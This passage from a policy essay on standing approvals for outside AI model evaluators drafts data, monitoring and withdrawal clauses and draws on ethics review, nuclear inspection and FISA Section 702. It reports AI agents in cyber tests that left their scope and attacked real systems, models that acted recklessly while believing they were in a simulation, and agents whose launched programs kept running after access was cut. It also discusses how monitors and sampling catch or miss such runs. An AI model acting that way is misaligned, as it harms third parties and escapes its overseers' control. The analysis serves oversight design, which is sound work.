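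The reviews did little to improve the study. Only 12% of the sites required a change in substance or procedure, and most resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. This is a single study, reported by researchers who had experienced the delays, and it compared committees rather than successive years. But it shows that additional reviews don't necessarily protect participants better.

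Much less is known about the problems that reviewers miss. Abbott and Grady (2011) surveyed research on US ethics committees and found plenty of evidence that the committees make inconsistent decisions, but little on how well the committees protect people. The case for ending yearly review therefore rests more on the known burden of the reviews than on proof that they caught no problems.

In one well-known failure, researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood in 1990 from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that it was for work on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the samples. A yearly review that covered only the progress of the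 diabetes study could easily have missed the new uses, so someone had to check each one against the original purpose.

### The privacy objection

Critics of broad approvals argue that people can't properly agree to uses nobody has thought of yet. The argument is stronger for chatbot users than for UK Biobank's volunteers, who at least chose to contribute to research. A broad approval also removes chances to notice that a collection has become dangerous when combined with earlier ones.

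Companies raise the objection too. Weller recalled platforms saying that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently, even though the platforms regularly sell it. A similar dispute arose under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended in July 2026 with a decision on how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Google had complained of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*.

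The AOL case shows that sharing data can put users in real danger, even though Google also has an obvious commercial reason to keep data from its rivals. Likewise, a platform that sells data to advertisers looks hypocritical when it complains about researchers, but those sales don't make its users any safer.

Researchers can argue more convincingly that they need long, regular series of data to tell a lasting trend from a bad week, and that monthly approvals wouldn't protect users if reviewers approved the same request each time. NTIA lists safeguards that apply to the data itself, such as collecting less of it and obscuring sensitive details before storage, which protect people even when reviewers aren't paying attention.

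This reply justifies a long-lasting approval, but not one that covers many purposes. A nonprofit can collect the same few fields for a year without anyone having to guess what it will do with them. If it wants to use them to study users' mental health, the reasons for the original approval no longer apply.

### Volume, storage and deletion

Evaluators often need less data than they ask for. Suppose 10% of suspicious conversations concern chemistry. A random sample of 500 conversations would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the error to about 0.4 points. The larger sample is roughly three times as precise but exposes ten times as many conversations, and the nonprofit doesn't need the extra precision if it only wants to know whether its tests are realistic.

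What happens when access ends depends largely on where the data is stored. Under Article 40, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled system they can't copy data out of. When their access stops, they have nothing to delete. If the company sends them files instead, they receive no new ones after the end date but still have the old ones. The European Commission's delegated act therefore has regulators consider storage periods and destruction plans where these apply, but it sets no standard period.

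Deleting the data immediately would protect users best, but the evaluator could not then defend its findings if the developer later disputed them. Vetted researchers already face part of this problem, because Coimisiún na Meán does not let them show the data to the reviewers of their papers. A reasonable compromise is to lock the data when the work ends, open it only to check a disputed result, and delete it on a fixed date.

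That date will often fall after the approval has expired, so the approval has to state which duties continue. Otherwise, an evaluator could argue that its promise not to identify anyone ended when its access did. The deletion rule also needs an exception for legal orders. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations users had deleted.

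### The data clause

The nonprofit decides to ask for a small monthly sample of conversations that the developer's misuse filters have flagged. The fifth clause might read:

1. The Evaluator may study how users seek help with cyberattacks and dangerous chemistry, in order to judge whether its four tests are realistic. It may not use the data for anything else.
2. Each month, the Developer picks 500 flagged conversations at random and removes names, contact details and account numbers. It leaves out users who have refused research use and accounts that it believes belong to children.
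3. The Evaluator's listed staff read the conversations in a secure environment on the Developer's computers. They may take out only written findings and counts, and no count may describe fewer than 20 users.
4. The Developer gives every user a new random label each month. The Evaluator does not try to identify anyone, link one month's conversations to another's, or combine them with other data about individuals.
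5. The Developer's privacy notice tells users about this research and how to refuse. An independent ethics committee approves the plan before the first collection.
6. The Evaluator may read each month's conversations for 90 days, or until this approval ends if that is sooner. The Developer then locks them and reopens them only to check a disputed finding.
7. The Developer deletes all the conversations, including backups, six months after this approval ends. If a user deletes a conversation or refuses research use before then, it removes that user's data within ten working days. Published counts may stand.
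8. The limits on purpose, identification, linkage and publication continue after this approval ends, for whatever reason it ends. So do the duties to lock and delete.
9. If the law requires either party to keep data for longer, that party tells the other unless the law forbids it, and uses the data only as the law requires.
10. Any new purpose, kind of data or link to another collection needs a new written decision from the Developer and the ethics committee.

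The sample can show whether the nonprofit's chemist asks the kind of questions that real users ask, but not how many dangerous requests the filters miss. To find that out, the nonprofit would have to look at conversations that no filter had flagged. If one in 10,000 of those were dangerous, its staff would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to find one dangerous one. The nonprofit would do better to design a second filter and ask the developer to run it on the unflagged conversations and let the nonprofit's staff read only the ones it picks out. This would add a new kind of data, so the tenth paragraph would require a separate decision first.

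## Checks while an approval is in force, and how it is suspended or withdrawn

After signing the approval, the developer no longer decides whether each test can go ahead. It therefore needs other ways to learn what the nonprofit is doing, and a way to stop the work if something goes wrong. The nonprofit needs some protection from that power, because the developer could also use it to stop tests with embarrassing results.

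Better checks can also change which tests belong under the approval. The earlier cost calculation assumed that limits and monitoring would catch 40% of bad tests, with monitoring costing £400 per test. If better checks caught 60% and cost £900 per test, the standing approval would cost £63,200 a year instead of £39,200. But separate review would then be worth its price only if one bad test would cost more than about £683,000, up from £394,000.

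### Six kinds of check

| Check | Who sees what | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer sees which tests, models and staff the evaluator plans to use | Before each run | Anything that departs from the plan |
| Complete records | Investigators see every prompt, answer, command and network connection | After the event | Actions on machines that keep no logs |
| Live monitoring | Software watches the agents and alerts the evaluator's staff on duty | During the run | Harmful actions that look like ordinary work |
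| Sampled review | A reviewer reads some runs in full | Days or weeks later | Rare events, and runs missing from the list |
| Periodic reports | The developer's responsible officer sees totals, incidents and changes | Monthly or quarterly | Whatever the evaluator overlooked or left out |
| Outside reviewer | A third party sees records from both sides | Once or twice a year, or after an incident | Recent problems, and records that neither side hands over |

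Only advance notice and live monitoring can prevent harm. The other checks detect it afterwards, which is good enough for a badly scored chemistry question but not for an attack on a third party's computer.

### Notice without a new permission

Nuclear inspectors have long worked under rules that treat permission and notice separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency drafted a model "Additional Protocol" that gives inspectors wider access to countries that sign it. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains the American version article by article.

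Article 12 of the protocol requires the United States to issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas within a month of a request. The visas last at least a year, and the government must renew them for as long as the inspector is assigned to the country. Inspectors therefore don't need a new visa for each trip, but the agency must still announce each visit under the protocol. It normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. When inspectors are already at a site for another inspection, two hours' notice is enough to visit other places there, and in exceptional cases they can give less. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes the same periods in the model text.

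The host country's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them, and may cover sensitive equipment or log off computers before a visit. The country can reject an inspector within three months of hearing about the appointment. If it doesn't respond by then, it is treated as having accepted. The agency must tell the country what it did and what it concluded.

The nonprofit could copy the two notice periods, giving one working day's notice of a monthly run and two hours' notice before repeating a test during that run. Its notice should name the model, the tests and the staff, but not the questions. The developer grants the approval but is also the company being examined, so it could prepare the model if it saw the questions in advance.

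The comparison has two limits. First, the United States kept the right to exclude anything of "direct national security significance" at its sole discretion, a right that countries without nuclear weapons don't have. A developer with a similar right could refuse almost any test by calling it sensitive. Second, notice covers only what people plan. The AI Security Institute could have given accurate notice of its July 2026 exercise without mentioning the attacks, because nobody there planned them.

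### Yearly approval of surveillance

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a much larger example of replacing individual decisions with later checks. Under the older procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government has to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008, Congress let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. Instead, a special court reviews the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect, and it can approve collection under those rules for up to a year.

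*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the community news site anoni.net, reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. If each target had needed a separate order that year, the court's eleven judges would have had to approve nearly 960 a day.

The agencies also collect messages between their targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches over several years, according to a court opinion that the government released in May 2023. In one case, an analyst searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence. The court had approved the rules for searching but not the individual searches, so the errors were found only through audits.

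The FBI tightened its procedures, and Congress went further in April 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), lists the main changes. FBI staff must write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American. They must also opt in to searching Section 702 data, which searches used to include by default. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. Congress restored a separate decision for the most intrusive step but left the choice of foreign targets under the yearly approval.

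The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) records 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. It gives the rate of compliance with the rules as 98.9%. If that rate applied to the whole of 2025, about 80 of that year's searches would have broken the rules.

These figures can be interpreted in more than one way. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, so the law can't explain all of it. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) focused on the latest rise, which ODNI described as slight. The compliance rate measures whether staff followed the FBI's rules, not whether a judge would have allowed the search. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* counts 56 changes in the 2024 law and finds that supporters and critics still disagree about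 what the numbers show.

The government attributes more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from Section 702, and senior officials warned Congress in November 2026 that delay in restoring the law would endanger lives. Critics object that the FBI still approves its own searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations want searches for Americans' private messages to require a court's approval. Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

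The law expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because Congress had provided that existing court orders would stay in force. The current order reportedly runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need individual orders again unless Congress acts. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but that accepting any risk Congress could avoid was irresponsible. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through its annual defence bill.

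An AI developer can also audit every one of the riskiest uses. The Justice Department can check about 20 FBI searches a day, and a nonprofit runs far fewer network exercises than that. But waiting up to 180 days to audit a monthly test is much too long, because the nonprofit could repeat a mistake five times before anyone noticed it.

### How much a sample can find

Reading every record of every test takes too long, so a reviewer may pick runs at random. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, ten of the 122 runs went out of scope. Suppose a reviewer had read 20 of them. The sample misses all ten bad runs only if they all fall among the 102 that nobody reads. The chance of that is

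(102 × 101 × … × 93) ÷ (122 × 121 × … × 113) ≈ 0.155.

The sample would therefore include at least one bad run about 85% of the time. If the reviewer recognised only 70% of the bad runs they read, the chance of finding one would fall to about 71%.

Sampling is much less effective when bad runs are rare. If one run in 500 is bad, a reviewer who reads 20 runs has only about a 4% chance of finding a bad one (1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 0.04). Reading 20 runs every month for a year raises that chance to only 38%, and reaching 95% would take about 1,500 runs. A clean sample of 20 is weak evidence of safety because it rules out only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

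A reviewer can improve the chance of finding a bad run by choosing which models to sample. Nine of the ten bad runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. A random sample of 20 of those 43 runs would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one bad run. Nobody knew beforehand which model would misbehave, but new and unusually capable models are a sensible place to start. Some of the sampled runs should still come from other models, because a sample confined to Mythos 5 would have missed the bad run by GPT-5.6 Sol.

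### Records missing from the search

A reviewer who checks a sample of records cannot find problems in records left off the list from which the sample is drawn. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had left out records when it investigated Claude models that attacked real systems during cyber tests. In July, it had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access.

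Anthropic found the missing set in August while it was collecting material for METR's investigation of the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

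Anthropic could do the wider search only because it had kept the records. It also used them to correct its first interpretation. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, which included rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

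The delay in detecting the incidents is harder to excuse. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress told the company that the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. An evaluator testing monthly could have repeated the same faulty test six times before anyone found the first failure.

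An evaluator should number every run as it starts, including runs that crash or are abandoned. The developer can compare the list of numbered runs with its own record of when the evaluator used the model. If the two differ, somebody has to explain why before the reviewer draws a sample.

### Watching runs as they happen

Live monitoring can shorten the delay from months to minutes. The AI Security Institute introduced it after its July incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, which is encouraging but limited evidence because Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find.

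The monitor for a cyber test has to allow attacks inside the test environment and react when one leaves it. The filters in ordinary products can't replace this monitor, because cyber tests usually run with such filters off. Claude Fable 5's cyber filters, for example, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but only if they had been on.

The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a small evaluator that staffs its monitor only during working hours would have to pause its agents overnight.

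### What an outside reviewer adds

The evaluator and the developer can both have reasons to overlook a problem. The evaluator wants to keep its access, and the developer may want a release without controversy. An outside reviewer has less reason to overlook one, as long as neither side can replace the reviewer after an unwelcome report.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a firm right to extend would protect METR better than a statement of intent.

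Readers also need to know what a reviewer's conclusions are based on. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. This shows outsiders where they have to trust METR, though they still can't check the evidence themselves. The members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings on the incidents in full, which would leave less for readers to take on trust.

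### Stopping a test

The evaluator's staff, an officer on call at the developer and the outside reviewer should each be able to stop a test that may be harming somebody, without asking a manager. A mistaken stop wastes a few hours of testing, whereas a delay could let an attack spread. The evaluator should also publish an emergency contact, because a stranger may notice the attack first.

Cancelling the access key stops the model from receiving new requests, but an agent may already have launched programs that keep running. In July, AISI therefore isolated the machines as well as disabling internal access to the most capable models. It then worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

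Staff should isolate a machine before they erase it. Under its second clause, the nonprofit must reset the test environment after every run, and doing so too soon could destroy the evidence.

A suspension should cover only what the problem affects. When an FBI search breaks the rules, for example, the staff involved immediately lose access to raw Section 702 data until a further review, but their colleagues can keep working. The nonprofit's chemist shouldn't have to stop because a colleague connected the network exercise to the wrong cable. If nobody knows the cause yet, a wider suspension is reasonable for a day or two.

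### Making sure that access has ended

Access can outlast permission if nobody cancels it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls this "access persistence". The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, which does not cover testing by government regulators.

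Hurel and colleagues found that developers still decide on access ad hoc and that security expectations are inconsistent. No shared international standard covers how developers should grant, secure, monitor and revoke access. Their main ratings for lingering access show why the depth of access matters:

| Type of access | Danger if it outlasts the approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Somebody can keep collecting information about the model |
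| Changes to the model's internals | High | Somebody can keep altering the model without permission |
| Connected tools and test environment | High | A hidden route through a tool can let an attacker return |
| Computing infrastructure | High | This access is the hardest to detect and revoke |

These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. The remedies are mostly ordinary computer security measures. Developers should issue credentials that expire automatically. Both sides should use a checklist when an evaluation ends, check regularly who still has access, and look for dormant accounts. Contracts should set out how access ends and require evaluators to destroy data.

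Suspending or withdrawing an approval cannot retrieve copies of a model that testers already have. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Cancelling the researchers' accounts could not have removed those copies. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can end access far more reliably.

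### Work left unfinished

A suspension can leave a test unfinished. Suppose the developer suspends access after the nonprofit has asked a new model 60 of its 100 chemistry questions. The nonprofit should be able to keep those answers and report them as incomplete. The developer shouldn't advertise the model as independently tested without mentioning the interruption.

The nonprofit also loses testing days if its approval is suspended before a release. If the developer had no good reason for the suspension, it should give the days back, either before the release or by keeping the same version available afterwards. The second remedy is weaker, since customers would already be using the model.

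Withdrawal doesn't have to end all testing. When Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, IAEA inspectors lost the wider access it had given them but could still inspect declared sites under an older agreement. Similarly, a developer that withdraws approval for the network exercises could keep its approval for the question bank.

### Withdrawal as punishment

A developer can usually punish an evaluator for a critical report without admitting it. During a year of testing, somebody will probably miss a deadline or mislabel a file, and the developer can give that mistake as its reason. An outsider then has to judge whether the mistake was the real reason.

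In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising and misinformation on its platform. The company said that their browser tool collected data without authorisation, and that it had acted to protect privacy in line with a Federal Trade Commission order. A senior official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook may still have had real privacy concerns, but it also cut off people whose findings embarrassed it.

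Hurel and colleagues recommend liability waivers for good-faith research, but none of their controls lets an evaluator appeal a loss of access. Companies subject to Section 702 orders are better protected, because they can challenge an order before the surveillance court and the government must go to the same court to force them to comply.

A court would usually be too slow for an evaluator with 20 days to test a model. The parties could instead name an arbitrator when they sign, before either side has anything to gain from a particular choice. The arbitrator would need access to confidential records and a deadline of a few weeks. An appeal to the developer's own board would cost less, but the board would be judging a decision that might protect the company's product.

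The approval should also list the permitted grounds for withdrawal and explicitly exclude the content of the evaluator's findings as a ground. If the developer withdraws access soon after receiving a critical draft, it should have to prove that it had another reason. Developers may object that an evaluator who had broken the rules could rush out a critical report to gain this protection. The objection has some merit, so the rule should change only who has to prove the reason for withdrawal, and it should never delay an emergency stop.

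Publishing the reasons for a withdrawal would also help, because a developer is less likely to invent a reason that it has to defend in public. Some reasons will contain security details, which the evaluator can leave out. The evaluator should not need the developer's permission to publish that it lost access, since the developer could otherwise hide the withdrawal as well as the findings.

### The checks and withdrawal clause

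The sixth clause might read:

1. The Evaluator gives one working day's written notice of each monthly run, naming the model, tests and staff. It may repeat a test during that run on two hours' notice. It does not have to disclose its questions.
2. The Evaluator numbers every run and records all prompts, answers, commands and network connections where no tested model can alter them. It copies these records before resetting the test environment and keeps them for a year after this approval ends. The fifth clause governs users' conversations.
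3. Software monitors every cyber exercise live, and a listed member of staff responds to its alerts. The agents pause when nobody is on duty.
4. An outside reviewer, whom both parties choose when they sign, reads every run on the simulated company network within five working days. The reviewer also reads every run that the monitor flags and 20 others each month, at least half of them chosen at random from the full list.
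5. The Evaluator sends a report each month on completed and abandoned runs, incidents and changes. It reports an out-of-scope action to the Developer within 24 hours and warns anybody at risk as soon as it can.
6. The Evaluator's listed staff, the Developer's officer on call and the outside reviewer may each stop a run at once. The Developer then cancels the affected keys and sessions, and the Evaluator isolates the machines and preserves the evidence. Each confirms this in writing within one working day.
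7. A suspension covers only the affected tests and people. It ends after ten working days unless the Developer gives written reasons for continuing it. If it was unjustified, the Developer replaces the lost testing days.
8. The Developer may withdraw this approval early only for a serious or repeated breach, a change in the law, or a danger that narrower limits cannot control. It gives ten working days' notice and its reasons. The Evaluator's findings, and their lawful publication, are never grounds for withdrawal.
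9. The Evaluator may appeal against a suspension or withdrawal to the arbitrator in the schedule, who decides within 15 working days. Tests that the dispute does not concern may continue. If the Developer acted within 90 days of receiving a critical draft, it must prove its grounds.
10. The Evaluator keeps the results it has already collected, subject to the fifth clause. It may publish the fact of a suspension or withdrawal and the reasons, except for details that would endanger security.

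This clause protects the nonprofit only while the approval lasts, because no arbitrator could order another year of testing. If the nonprofit also tests other companies' models and gets its money elsewhere, it can risk publishing a critical report even when renewal is near.
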